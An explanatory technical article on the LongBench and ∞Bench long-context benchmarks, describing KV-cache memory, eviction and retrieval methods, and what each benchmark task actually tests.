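# LongBench and ∞Bench: what they measure and how retrieval-based memory methods are compared on them

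## How a language model holds a long input, and which methods are compared

LongBench and ∞Bench are collections of tests for language models that have to read long inputs, such as novels, meeting transcripts and code repositories. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *LongBench*, assembled 21 datasets in English and Chinese; the English ones average 6,711 words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *∞BENCH*, followed with 12 tasks whose inputs average more than 100,000 tokens. Both groups designed their tests for language models in general, but researchers have since also used them to compare memory methods, which let a model consult only part of a long input at a time. Judging such a comparison requires some knowledge of what a model stores while it reads, because the methods differ in how much of that information they keep and when they choose what to keep.

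### Tokens, the context window and attention

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This section uses Llama 3.1 8B, a downloadable model that Meta released in July 2024, as its example because many comparisons still use it as their base model, the model to which a memory method is applied. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English.

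A model's context window is the longest input, in tokens, that its makers built or trained it to process. Llama 3.1 has a window of 128K (131,072) tokens, or roughly half a million characters of English, the length of a fair-sized novel. Meta did most of the training on sequences of 8K tokens and raised the window to 128K in a later stage of training.

Inside the model, tokens exchange information through attention. Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, likens it to a database lookup. Each layer of the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. A database returns the value whose key equals the query. Attention returns a blend of all the values, with the most weight on those whose keys resemble the query most. For one query $q$, the formula that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced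 comes to

$$o(q)=\sum_{i\in S} w_i\,v_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$, $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops the scores from growing with $d$. $S$ is the set of tokens that the query can attend to. In ordinary attention, $S$ contains only the current token and all the tokens before it. Most of the methods compared on LongBench and ∞Bench are rules for making $S$ smaller.

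Each layer runs this lookup several times in parallel, in units called heads, and a method may pick a different $S$ for each head. In many recent models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so four query heads share each set of keys and values.

### The KV cache

Later tokens cannot alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so a model can compute them once and keep them in a store called the KV cache. It can discard each token's query after use, since the query affects only that token's own output. According to Serret, recomputing everything at each new token takes work that grows with the cube of the total number of tokens, while with a cache the work grows with the square.

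The model then runs in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole input, many tokens in parallel, and fills the cache. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, and for each new token it adds one entry to the cache and reads all the others. Singh (2026) explains in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that prefill is limited by the speed of arithmetic and decoding by the speed of fetching data from memory. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Attention over the cache of Llama 3.1 8B needs only about four operations per byte, so the chip spends most of that time waiting for data.

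The size of the cache follows from the model's dimensions. For each token the model stores a key and a value (a factor of 2) in each of 32 layers, for 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions, and each number takes 2 bytes at 16-bit precision:

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB per token}$$

A full window of 131,072 tokens therefore takes 16 GiB. This can also appear as 17.2 GB, in decimal gigabytes, or as 16.8 GB if 128K is counted as 128,000 tokens.

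The model's eight billion parameters take up about 16 GB at the same precision, so at full window the cache takes up about as much memory as the model itself. An H100 with 80 GB of memory can hold the model and three full caches, not counting working space. The GPU needs about 5 milliseconds to read one full cache, and it must do so for every token of the answer. Grouped-query attention already makes the cache much smaller than the 64 GiB it would take up with 32 key-value heads.

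Newer designs shrink the cache further. Qwen3.6-27B is more than three times as large, but only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, and *Minima-KV* (2026) puts its cache at 8 GiB for 128K tokens. The same percentage saving can therefore free quite different amounts of memory on different base models.

The two benchmarks require very different amounts of cache. Zhang and colleagues put the typical LongBench input at around 10,000 tokens, for which Llama 3.1 8B needs about 1.3 GB, an amount current hardware handles easily. The inputs for ∞Bench's questions about English novels average 192,600 tokens, which would need about 25 GB and exceed the model's context window. LongBench can show whether a method harms the answers, but few people were short of the memory the method saves on inputs of that length.

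### The four things compared

The full-context baseline is the same base model run on the whole input with ordinary attention. It keeps every cache entry and attends to all of them, so it saves no memory or time. It is the natural reference point but not a strict upper bound on quality. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *ParisKV* that their method, which attends to a selected few entries, matches or outperforms full attention on long inputs.

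KV eviction permanently discards the cache entries that a rule marks as unimportant. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and a sliding window of recent ones. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, and SnapKV keeps those that the last part of the prompt attends to. These methods choose what to discard during reading or at the end of prefill, before the model has written most of its answer. If the question comes at the end of the prompt, SnapKV's selection is suited to that question, and the evidence needed for a second question about the same document may be gone.

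*Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (Mai and Kim, 2026) has a results table typical of this family. On 16 LongBench datasets, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B averages 49.5 with its full cache. When the cache is limited to an average of 128 entries per head, the model averages 38.9 with StreamingLLM, 42.3 with SnapKV and 45.2 with the paper's own method, LaProx.

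KV retrieval keeps all the entries, often in cheaper CPU memory, and attends to only a few of them at each decoding step. In the formula above, $S$ changes with every query. An entry skipped at one step remains available at the next, but the method can still choose the wrong entries. Scoring every key exactly would require reading all the keys, so most methods score a compressed version instead. ShadowKV, for instance, averages the keys of eight neighbouring tokens and ranks the averages.

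A method's token budget is the number or share of tokens it may attend to at each step. ShadowKV's default is 1.56% of the input. In *KV Cache Offloading for Context-Intensive Tasks*, Bocharnikov, Ermakov and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of this family on tasks that require looking up many facts, and accuracy fell significantly. They compared the stand-ins with an "oracle" that always picks the keys with the highest true scores, and attributed the loss to poor selection. A method can therefore keep the whole input and still fail to find the tokens it needs.

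External memory works on text, outside the model. In its usual form, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a separate search program splits the document into passages, ranks them against the question and puts the best few into the prompt. This happens before prefill, so the model computes keys and values only for what the search returned. The full text stays in the store, but for that answer the model can't use the other passages, and it reads the chosen ones out of context. Bai and colleagues tried this on LongBench and found that it helped models that were weak on long inputs, though these still trailed models that handled them well.

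Papers often call both of the last two families "retrieval". Qi and colleagues distinguish between them and call them complementary, which seems right because a system can fetch passages from a large archive and then apply KV retrieval to the resulting long prompt.

### Two aims that results tables mix

Some methods aim to let a model read beyond the window it was trained for, while others aim to save memory or time inside that window. They address two obstacles that Zhang and colleagues identify: models' apparent inability to handle sequences longer than those they were trained on, and the amount of computation long sequences require.

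Two of Meta's models show why the distinction matters. Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, and Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, have the same number of layers and heads, but Meta trained the first for 8K tokens and the second for 128K. If someone applies the same KV-retrieval method to both and asks about a 100,000-token novel, the input is longer than Llama 3 was trained to handle but within the range for Llama 3.1.

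Llama 3 has no usable full-context baseline, so a method has to be compared with a shortened input or with another extension method. A gain over a shortened input mainly shows that the model does better when it reads more of the book. Llama 3.1 does have a full-context baseline, and comparing a method with it shows how much selecting parts of the input lowers the score. "Better than the baseline" with Llama 3 and "1 point below the baseline" with Llama 3.1 therefore measure different things, and a table that lists them side by side can't be used to rank the methods. InfLLM and EM-LLM, two KV-retrieval methods from 2024, mainly aimed to beat a shortened input or another extension method, while Quest, from the same year, aimed to match the full-context score.

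Methods that work inside the window also differ in what they save. Eviction shrinks the cache, which saves both memory and the time spent reading it. Reading a selected part of a full cache saves only time. In Singh's analysis, it cuts the data fetched at each step but "offers no capacity relief". Moving the cache to CPU memory frees space on the main chip, but the selected entries must then travel over a slower link. Any method that makes its selection after prefill still needs the same computation to read the input. Of the three families, only external memory avoids most of that computation, because the model never reads the passages that the search left out.

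### Why people wanted shared tests

Before suites like LongBench, papers on long inputs relied on two kinds of evidence. One was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, averaged over all its tokens; lower is better. Perplexity does show when a model fails outright. *Giraffe* (2023) found that it rises sharply once the input passes the length a model can handle, about 2K tokens for the original LLaMA. However, the paper also found that at lengths the model could handle, accuracy on fact-finding tasks dropped steeply as the input grew, while perplexity hardly changed.

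The likely reason is that most tokens are predictable from the text just before them. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024), LLaMA2, with a window of 4,096 tokens, reached perplexity comparable to that of models with far longer windows. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) adds a theoretical argument that, because perplexity averages over every token, a model can make a confident mistake on an input and still come arbitrarily close to a perfect score on that input.

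*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes an experiment in which perplexity on long government reports did correlate with scores on LongBench and other long-input tests. The experiment extended a single base model, LLaMA2-7B, by six different methods. Comparisons of memory methods also hold the base model fixed, so perplexity may be more useful for them than its reputation suggests. But none of the six methods discards cache entries. Eviction that keeps recent tokens leaves next-word prediction largely intact even when it removes the one sentence a question depends on, so I would not expect perplexity to reflect the loss.

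The other kind of evidence was the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence in a long text and requires the model to retrieve it. In a common version, the sentence says that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and the long text is a collection of essays. The test can expose a method that loses distant text. For example, *Long-Context Language Modeling with Parallel Context Encoding* (2024) notes that StreamingLLM struggles to copy tokens far from the current position. But passing the test proves much less. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues tested 17 models in *RULER* (2024), and nearly all found the needle, but almost all did much worse on harder artificial tasks as the input grew. *Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models with Lifelong ICL and Task Haystack* (2024) found the same pattern in 14 models. Their needle scores were near-perfect,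 but none did satisfactorily on a test that required more than copying. The needle test is probably even easier for memory methods, since a single odd sentence among essays is easy to pick out and fits in a tiny token budget.

Bai and colleagues built LongBench around question answering, summarization, code completion and other recognizable tasks, citing the weaknesses of both kinds of evidence. Zhang and colleagues used longer inputs in ∞Bench because some models by then claimed context windows of 200K tokens, while existing suites averaged around 10K. They also designed it so that retrieving a limited number of passages would not be enough. Bocharnikov and colleagues disagree about the result, classing both suites as low in "context intensity", meaning that an average problem needs fewer than three separate pieces of the input.

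## What LongBench tests, task by task

Bocharnikov and colleagues' figure of fewer than three pieces of input per problem is an average over tasks that have little in common. Some LongBench questions depend on one sentence of a research paper, and others on every paragraph of the input. In a few datasets, nearly everything the model needs is in the last few hundred words of the prompt. A memory method can do well on one of these and badly on another, so readers need to know the mix of tasks to interpret its average score.

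### The suite and the layout of an item

Bai and colleagues sorted the 21 datasets into six categories: single-document question answering (QA), multi-document QA, summarization, few-shot learning, synthetic tasks and code completion. Fourteen datasets are in English, five are in Chinese and two are code. The code datasets have 500 items each, MultiFieldQA-en has 150 and the others have 200 each, for a total of 4,750. The Chinese items average 13,386 characters.

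Six of LongBench's datasets come directly from earlier work, ten are adapted from it and five are new. The paper does not list which is which, but the dataset card from THUDM, the Tsinghua University group that publishes the data, describes how each was built in enough detail to work it out. The five new ones are the English and Chinese versions of MultiFieldQA and PassageRetrieval, plus PassageCount. The six reused directly are most likely NarrativeQA, Qasper, GovReport, QMSum, MultiNews and LCC.

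Each item has a long context, usually a short input such as a question, and a reference answer. The prompt generally gives instructions, then the context, then the instructions again and the input. This order suits SnapKV, which uses the end of the prompt to choose what to keep in its cache. Five datasets (GovReport, MultiNews, VCSUM, PassageCount and LCC) have no separate input. This leaves a text search with no query for ranking passages, so anyone testing RAG on these datasets must write one or leave the datasets out. Bai and colleagues ran their RAG tests only on the eight QA datasets.

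Many comparisons of memory methods drop the Chinese datasets, which leaves 16. *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025) cites Llama's lack of support for Chinese as the reason. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report the same 16 in *InfLLM*.

The table below combines the original lengths and metrics with token counts from a May 2026 repackaging of the data on Hugging Face, counted with OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer. F1 and ROUGE-L measure overlap with the wording of a reference answer, and edit similarity measures how closely a generated line of code matches the real one. The last column is based on how each dataset was built, and individual items vary.

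| Category | Dataset | Average length | Mean tokens | Metric | What the answer draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-document QA | NarrativeQA | 18,409 words | 29,800 | F1 | One or more passages of a story |
| | Qasper | 3,619 words | 4,900 | F1 | One or a few passages |
| | MultiFieldQA-en | 4,559 words | 7,000 | F1 | One or a few passages |
| | MultiFieldQA-zh | 6,701 characters | 7,300 | F1 | One or a few passages |
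| Multi-document QA | HotpotQA | 9,151 words | 12,800 | F1 | Two passages |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 4,887 words | 7,100 | F1 | Two to four passages |
| | MuSiQue | 11,214 words | 15,600 | F1 | Two to four passages |
| | DuReader | 15,768 characters | 17,600 | ROUGE-L | Some of 20 documents |
| Summarization | GovReport | 8,734 words | 10,200 | ROUGE-L | Whole report |
| | QMSum | 10,614 words | 13,900 | ROUGE-L | Parts of a meeting |
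| | MultiNews | 2,113 words | 2,600 | ROUGE-L | All the articles |
| | VCSUM | 15,380 characters | 16,900 | ROUGE-L | Whole transcript |
| Few-shot learning | TREC | 5,177 words | 6,800 | Accuracy | Examples of the right class |
| | TriviaQA | 8,209 words | 11,800 | F1 | Passage at the end of the prompt |
| | SAMSum | 6,258 words | 9,200 | ROUGE-L | Dialogue at the end of the prompt |
| | LSHT | 22,337 characters | 26,300 | Accuracy | Examples of the right class |
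| Synthetic | PassageCount | 11,141 words | 14,900 | Accuracy | Every passage |
| | PassageRetrieval-en | 9,289 words | 12,500 | Accuracy | One passage of 30 |
| | PassageRetrieval-zh | 6,745 characters | 7,800 | Accuracy | One passage |
| Code completion | LCC | 1,235 words | 3,200 | Edit similarity | Mostly the preceding lines |
| | RepoBench-P | 4,206 words | 10,800 | Edit similarity | Preceding lines and one snippet |

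### Evidence on how much of the input a task needs

LongBench has no labels showing whether a task needs the full input or only part of it. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later suite by a different group, labels each of its tasks this way. Two other sources help make this distinction for the original LongBench tasks.

Yang (2024), in *Retrieval Or Holistic Understanding?*, cut spans of many lengths out of each document and recorded how often Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could answer from the span alone. Yang used the results to estimate, for each problem, the length of the shortest span that is enough and the number of such spans in the document. A problem mainly tests retrieval if that span is short and rare. It is easy if many short spans are enough, and it requires what Yang calls holistic understanding if no short span is enough. The cut-offs between these classes are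 a matter of choice. When Yang repeated the estimates with PaLM 2-S, the two models' rankings of problems agreed only moderately, with median correlations of 0.43 for span length and 0.41 for the number of spans. The classes are therefore more reliable for describing whole datasets than single questions.

The other source is a set of StreamingLLM scores, which show roughly how well a model does with little more than the end of the prompt. Xiao and colleagues ran Mistral 7B, which has a 32K-token context window, both unmodified and with StreamingLLM and a 6K window. Where the two scores are close on long items, the middle of the input contributes little to the score.

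### Question answering

NarrativeQA consists of questions about whole novels or film scripts, and its items are by far the longest of the English tasks. Mistral's score on it falls from 22.1 to 17.9 with StreamingLLM.

Qasper consists of questions about natural language processing papers, written and answered by people who work in that field. The prompt includes an instruction to write "unanswerable" if the paper does not contain the answer. This can slightly distort comparisons, because a model that has lost the relevant passage may also reply "unanswerable", which is the correct answer on some items.

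Bai and colleagues made MultiFieldQA to cover documents from more fields. They collected legal documents, government reports, encyclopedia articles and academic papers, and had doctoral students write one question and a short, definite answer for each. They told the students to spread the evidence as randomly as possible through the documents, so a method that always keeps the beginning and end of the input gets no systematic advantage. StreamingLLM lowers Mistral's score on the English version from 47.7 to 39.1, although the average item is only slightly longer than the 6K window.

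For multi-document QA in English, the group used three collections of questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles:

- HotpotQA has questions that people wrote after reading two related paragraphs.
- 2WikiMultihopQA has questions generated from templates, with up to five steps of reasoning.
- MuSiQue chains simple questions into questions of up to four steps, which annotators then paraphrased.

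In the original datasets, each question comes with two to four supporting paragraphs and some distractors. Bai and colleagues replaced these paragraphs with the complete Wikipedia passages they came from. They started with the supporting passages, added distractors until the context reached a maximum length, and then shuffled all the passages. The longest item in each of the three datasets has about 16,350 tokens in the Hugging Face counts, which suggests a limit of around 16K.

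One 2WikiMultihopQA question asks where the director of the film *Requiem for Dominic* was born. Answering it normally takes two articles, one about the film, which names the director, and one about the director, which gives the birthplace. A text search that ranks passages once against the question will probably find the film's article, but the question doesn't contain the director's name, so the second article may rank no higher than a distractor. KV retrieval could still pick out the second article at a later decoding step, but there are few such steps because the evaluation limits answers on these three datasets to 32 tokens.

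DuReader, the Chinese counterpart, consists of questions and documents from the search company Baidu. Each question comes with 20 documents, some related to it and the rest picked at random from the full collection. The random documents should be easier to rule out than the distractors in the English datasets, which were chosen for particular questions.

Yang's estimates put most QA tasks towards the retrieval end, so QA is the part of LongBench that most directly tests whether a method selects the right tokens. MultiFieldQA falls in between, because its answers often require finding a passage and then reasoning about it or condensing it.

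### Summarization

GovReport contains reports by the US Government Accountability Office and Congressional Research Service, each with a human-written summary. MultiNews has clusters of two to ten news articles on the same event. VCSUM has transcripts of Chinese meetings, from which Bai and colleagues chose long segments. In all three tasks, the model has to summarize the entire input.

QMSum also uses transcripts of meetings, 232 in total, but each item includes a query about a specific topic, so a method can concentrate on the parts of the meeting that deal with it. In their own suite, Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish summaries of a whole text, which need the full input, from summaries of one subtopic, which need only part of it.

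StreamingLLM only slightly lowers scores on summarizing whole reports, which looks like the hardest case for a method that discards most of the report. Mistral drops from 31.1 to 29.8 on GovReport, even though the average report is well over the 6K window. It does not drop on MultiNews, but those items average 2,600 tokens and mostly fit in the window. Yang classes GovReport as a task that needs much of the input, so the small loss probably has more to do with the metric. A summary can share much of its wording with the reference while omitting whole sections of the report. Bai and colleagues suspected that ROUGE-L was not sensitive enough to separate strong models from weak ones on these tasks.

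### Few-shot learning

In the few-shot learning tasks, the long context is a series of solved examples, and the model must solve another of the same kind. For each item, Bai and colleagues picked a random number of examples, from 100 to 600 for TREC, 10 to 100 for SAMSum, 10 to 40 for LSHT and 2 to 24 for TriviaQA.

TREC's examples are short questions, each labeled with one of 50 question types. LSHT's examples are Chinese news articles, each labeled with one of 24 classes. To label a new item, the model needs a few similar examples and the exact wording of the label. If a method discards every example of a class, the model has to guess that wording. This will seldom happen to a common class when there are hundreds of examples, which fits Yang's finding that a large share of TREC problems are easy, in that many different short spans would each be enough to solve them.

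TriviaQA and SAMSum are weaker tests of memory than their lengths suggest. A TriviaQA item ends with a new passage and a question about it, and a SAMSum item ends with a new chat conversation to summarize. The earlier examples in each prompt mainly show what an answer should look like. An average TriviaQA prompt is about twice as long as StreamingLLM's 6K window, but Mistral scores 85.6 with StreamingLLM and 86.0 without it. Yang also found that Gemini could answer many TriviaQA questions with no context.

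This affects how to interpret LongBench results in KV-eviction papers. TREC, TriviaQA and SAMSum are three of the 16 datasets these papers usually use, and any rule that keeps recent tokens should do reasonably well on at least two of them.

### Synthetic tasks

For each item in PassageRetrieval-en, Bai and colleagues sampled 30 passages from English Wikipedia and had GPT-3.5-Turbo summarize one. The model under test receives all 30 passages and the summary, and must give the number of the summarized passage. The Chinese version works the same way with text from C4, a large collection of web pages.

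PassageRetrieval-en and TriviaQA have similar average lengths, which makes them useful to compare. StreamingLLM barely changes the score on TriviaQA, but on PassageRetrieval-en, where its window holds about half the passages, it cuts Mistral's score by about half, from 86.9 to 42.2.

External memory can fail on this task even when the search finds the right passage. The passages average around 300 words, so a search program that splits the text into 200-word pieces can return part of the right passage without the number at its head, which the model needs to answer. RAG systems should therefore split this dataset at the passage boundaries, so that each number stays with its passage.

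Current models get nearly perfect scores on this task. In *Double-P* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scores 97.7 with full attention, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scores 95.5. In 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 71.0, and six of the eight models that Bai and colleagues tested scored 30.5 or less. The dataset can still show that a method lowers accuracy, but it leaves little room to show an improvement. The four selection methods in *Double-P* lower Llama's score to between 95.8 and 96.7, a drop of roughly two to four questions in 200.

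PassageCount is meant to require the whole input. The model has to say how many different passages there are in a set that can contain repeats. For each item, Bai and colleagues chose a total between 17 and 50 passages, chose how many different passages to draw from, drew with repetition until they reached the total, and shuffled the result. The model must be able to compare each passage with all the others, so a method that drops passages can get the count right only by luck.

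Of the LongBench tasks, this one's design most clearly penalizes discarding input, but in practice it adds mainly noise to comparisons between methods, because full attention fails as well. The eight models of 2023 scored between 1.0 and 6.5, which Bai and colleagues call almost random, and Xiao and colleagues report 8.5 for Llama 3 8B. When the baseline gets only about 17 of 200 questions right, a memory method can hardly score much lower.

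### Code completion

Both code datasets require the model to predict the next line of a program. LCC gives it the preceding lines of a single file from GitHub, in Python, C# or Java.

RepoBench-P asks the model to predict the next line of code, given Python or Java code from several files of one repository. Bai and colleagues used the original dataset's hardest setting, in which the next line uses a module that has not yet appeared in the current file, so the most helpful code is elsewhere in the repository. The context contains shuffled snippets from other files, including the one the original dataset marks as best for the prediction, followed by the preceding lines of the current file.

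A memory method thus has one snippet to find. The local code is at the end of the prompt, which most methods keep. This code seems to account for most of the score, since StreamingLLM lowers Mistral's RepoBench-P result only from 54.1 to 51.5. The metric gives partial credit for a line that resembles the correct one, and a model can often guess a line's general form from the code just above it.

The evidence is mixed on whether LCC needs the whole input. Yang's estimates suggest that part of it does, but they may overstate this, because a span from the middle of a file does not show where the code breaks off, however useful the rest of the span is. The StreamingLLM score, 55.4 against 57.4, is inconclusive too, because most LCC items fit within 6K tokens.

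### How long the inputs really are

LongBench's published average lengths range from 1,235 words for LCC to 18,409 for NarrativeQA. THUDM counts words by splitting the text at spaces, and counts characters for Chinese, to avoid depending on any one tokenizer. But memory methods work in tokens, and the datasets rank differently by token count. In the Hugging Face counts, code takes about 2.6 tokens per word, compared with 1.6 for NarrativeQA. RepoBench-P has fewer than half as many words as GovReport but slightly more tokens, and MultiNews replaces LCC as the shortest dataset.

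The spread in item length matters when a method has a fixed token budget. A budget of 1,024 tokens covers 39% of an average MultiNews item and about 3% of an average NarrativeQA item. An average score over datasets therefore mixes mild and severe compression, even though the paper reports a single budget.

According to Xiao and colleagues, 95% of LongBench items are no longer than 31K tokens. *QUOKA* (2026) gives an average of 12K tokens and a maximum above 60K with the Llama tokenizer, and the longest item in the Hugging Face version, from NarrativeQA, has 65,293 tokens. Every item therefore fits in the 128K window of Llama 3.1 8B, and the longest would need a KV cache of about 8.6 GB. For that model and most newer ones, LongBench tests how well a method selects from text that fits in the window. Llama 3 8B has an 8K window, which is too short for the average item in 10 of the 16 English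 and code datasets, so for that model LongBench largely tests reading beyond the window. ∞Bench and *LongBench v2* (2024) cover much longer inputs. *LongBench v2* is a separate set of questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words.

A full run still takes some popular models 15 to 30 hours on eight consumer graphics cards, according to Huang, Ling and colleagues (2025) in *MiniLongBench*. They reduced the suite to 237 items by grouping similar items based on their text and the results of 20 models, then keeping one item from each group. The smaller version needs 4.5% of the original computation and ranks models in nearly the same order as the full one, with an average rank correlation of 0.97.

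That result covers more than 60 quite different language models. Variants of one base model with different memory methods often score within a point of each other, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether the small version's 237 items can distinguish them. They probably can't, since only 6 come from NarrativeQA and 4 from PassageCount. The small version is better for catching a broken implementation than for ranking methods.

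### LongBench-E

In LongBench, text length varies with the task, so a low score on NarrativeQA could reflect the length of the stories or the difficulty of the questions. Bai and colleagues built LongBench-E to separate the effects of length and task. They sampled items from each of 13 English and code datasets in three length bands: under 4,000 words, 4,000 to 8,000, and over 8,000. NarrativeQA, MuSiQue and QMSum are not among the 13. Most datasets have 100 items in each band, and LongBench-E has 3,668 items in total.

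The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k averaged 51.5 in the shortest band and 42.4 in the longest, which the paper gives as a drop of 17%. The paper gives a drop of 4% for ChatGLM2-6B-32k, a small model that Tsinghua and the company Zhipu AI had trained on longer inputs, but the averages in the paper's table, 44.2 and 43.1, give a drop of about 2.5%.

The way these averages came about is still instructive for anyone using LongBench-E today:

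- **More length can help.** Longer TREC items contain more examples, and seven of the eight models scored higher on them in the longest band than in the shortest. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k rose from 57.7 to 75.3. Its overall drop came mostly from multi-document QA and PassageRetrieval.
- **Some cells are tiny.** MultiFieldQA-en has only 13 items in the longest band, and Qasper has 24. ChatGLM2-6B-32k scored 44.8 on MultiFieldQA-en in the middle band and 57.4 in the longest. Without that jump on 13 questions, its average for the longest band would have been about a point lower and its overall drop nearly twice as large.
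- **Part of the drop is truncation.** The longest items exceed a 16K window, with some LCC items reaching 49,200 tokens. On those, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k never saw the whole input.

Researchers still use LongBench-E to compare methods, but they do not always break down the results by input length, as it was designed to allow. *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports only one score per category, so its table cannot show whether a method deteriorates as inputs grow. Its base models are versions of Llama 2 7B with extended context windows. With full attention, the 32K version scores 2.8 on single-document QA and 6.1 on multi-document QA, but 65.4 on few-shot learning and 60.9 on code.

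Shang and colleagues report that their method slightly beats full attention on this model, 23.24 to 23.13. It gains nine points on summarization and loses some in every other category. The QA scores are so close to zero that the comparison barely tests whether the method keeps the evidence needed to answer a question.

*Double-P* reports results on 13 LongBench datasets, the same number as LongBench-E, but it has NarrativeQA, MuSiQue and QMSum in place of TREC, SAMSum and PassageCount. Its averages are therefore not comparable with averages over LongBench-E or over the usual 16 datasets.

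## What ∞Bench tests, task by task

Every LongBench item fits in the 128K window of Llama 3.1 8B. In most of ∞Bench's 12 tasks, the average item fills most of that window or exceeds it. Tasks with long inputs differ in how much of the input the model needs. In one ∞Bench task, the model must find a five-digit number in 122,400 tokens of irrelevant text. In another, it may have to find the median of a long list of numbers, which depends on all of them.

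### The suite and its lengths

Zhang and colleagues took two of the twelve tasks from earlier papers and designed the other ten. Programs generated the items for seven tasks. The group annotated the other five by hand, and at least two other people checked each annotation. The lengths in the table come from the published paper.

| Domain | Task | Items | Mean input tokens | Mean answer tokens | What the model has to do |
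|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Retrieve.PassKey | 590 | 122,400 | 2 | Find a 5-digit number in irrelevant text |
| | Retrieve.Number | 590 | 122,400 | 4 | Find a 10-digit number with repeated digits |
| | Retrieve.KV | 500 | 121,100 | 22.7 | Look up one identifier in a long list of pairs |
| Novels | En.Sum | 103 | 103,500 | 1,100 | Summarize a novel |
| | En.QA | 351 | 192,600 | 4.8 | Answer a question about a novel |
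| | En.MC | 229 | 184,400 | 5.3 | Choose one of four answers about a novel |
| | Zh.QA | 189 | 2,068,600 | 6.3 | Answer a question about a Chinese book |
| Dialogue | En.Dia | 200 | 103,600 | 3.4 | Name a masked character in a script |
| Code | Code.Debug | 394 | 114,700 | 4.8 | Choose which of four functions has an error |
| | Code.Run | 400 | 75,200 | 1.3 | Work out what a chain of functions returns |
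| Mathematics | Math.Find | 350 | 87,900 | 1.3 | Find the median or an extreme value in a list |
| | Math.Calc | 50 | 43,900 | 43,900 | Give every running total of a long sum |

The tasks have 3,946 items in total. *InfiniteBench*, the group's public repository, lists different figures for three tasks: 171,500 tokens for En.Sum, 89,900 tokens for Retrieve.KV and 175 items for Zh.QA. The repository's figure for En.Sum is more plausible, because En.Sum uses the same set of novels as En.QA and En.MC.

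Zhang and colleagues put the suite's average length at about 200,000 tokens, but it falls to about 121,000 without the 189 Zh.QA items. An average Zh.QA input would need a KV cache of about 271 GB on Llama 3.1 8B, if the model could process an input that long.

An average score across ∞Bench can therefore mix the two aims distinguished in the first section. A PassKey item of average length just fits in Llama 3.1 8B's context window, but an En.QA novel of average length is too long for it.

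Some implementations of ∞Bench also omit tasks. The one in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, has nine tasks and leaves out En.Sum, En.QA and Zh.QA because they need ROUGE scoring. It keeps only one of the four tasks based on novels, the multiple-choice one.

### Retrieval: PassKey, Number and KV

PassKey comes from a 2023 paper by Amirkeivan Mohtashami and Martin Jaggi. A short passage hidden in irrelevant text gives the pass key, says to remember it, and gives it again. The prompt ends by asking for the key. Zhang and colleagues put this passage at 59 evenly spaced positions and made ten items with different keys for each position. The even spacing makes the test hard for methods that keep only the beginning and end of the input. StreamingLLM with a 6K window, for example, would retain the key in only about 5% of items.

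Number has the same layout as PassKey, but the key has ten digits with runs of repeats, such as 9998877762. ∞Bench includes it because models in the first experiments had trouble telling repeated digits apart. YaRN-Mistral, a version of Mistral 7B with its context window extended to 128K, scored 92.7 on PassKey and 56.6 on Number. Both tasks require a method to find the right place in the text, but Number also requires it to preserve the exact digits.

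In KV, which Nelson Liu and colleagues introduced, the input is a long list of pairs, each linking one random 32-digit identifier to another, and the model has to give the partner of one of them. Since an identifier takes about 23 tokens, an input holds roughly 2,000 pairs. Every pair has the same format, so only the characters of the requested identifier distinguish the right one. An exact string search would find it at once, but an embedding search ranks passages by similarity of meaning, and random identifiers have very little meaning to compare.

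### Novels and scripts

Zhang and colleagues took their English novels from SparkNotes and CliffsNotes, two study-guide websites. Models' training data probably includes many of these books, or discussions of them. To keep models from answering from memory, annotators replaced the names of main characters and other prominent entities with unrelated ones in the text, questions and answers. They kept the original names in some novels that were too new or obscure for models to identify.

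∞Bench replaces the names in its stories but leaves the plots intact, so a model may still recognize a famous story from its events. This matters when comparing memory methods, because a model can answer from what it learned in training even after a method has discarded the relevant chapter.

To defeat the retrieval of a few passages, the group wrote mainly two types of question for En.QA and Zh.QA:

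- **Aggregation** questions combine details from across the book. One example asks how much money a character spent on lunch in total. If the character bought lunch six times, a search that returns the five best passages gives the wrong total.
- **Filtering** questions pick out one event from several similar ones. One example asks for the color of the dress a character wore on meeting another character for the second time. Passages about the first and third meetings match the question about equally well, and the model needs to know their order to choose between them.

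En.MC has the same kind of questions, but each comes with four answer choices that the annotators tried to make hard to tell apart. A model that guesses at random will score about 25%.

In En.Sum, the model summarizes a whole novel. The reference summaries come from the web, with comments and other non-summary material removed.

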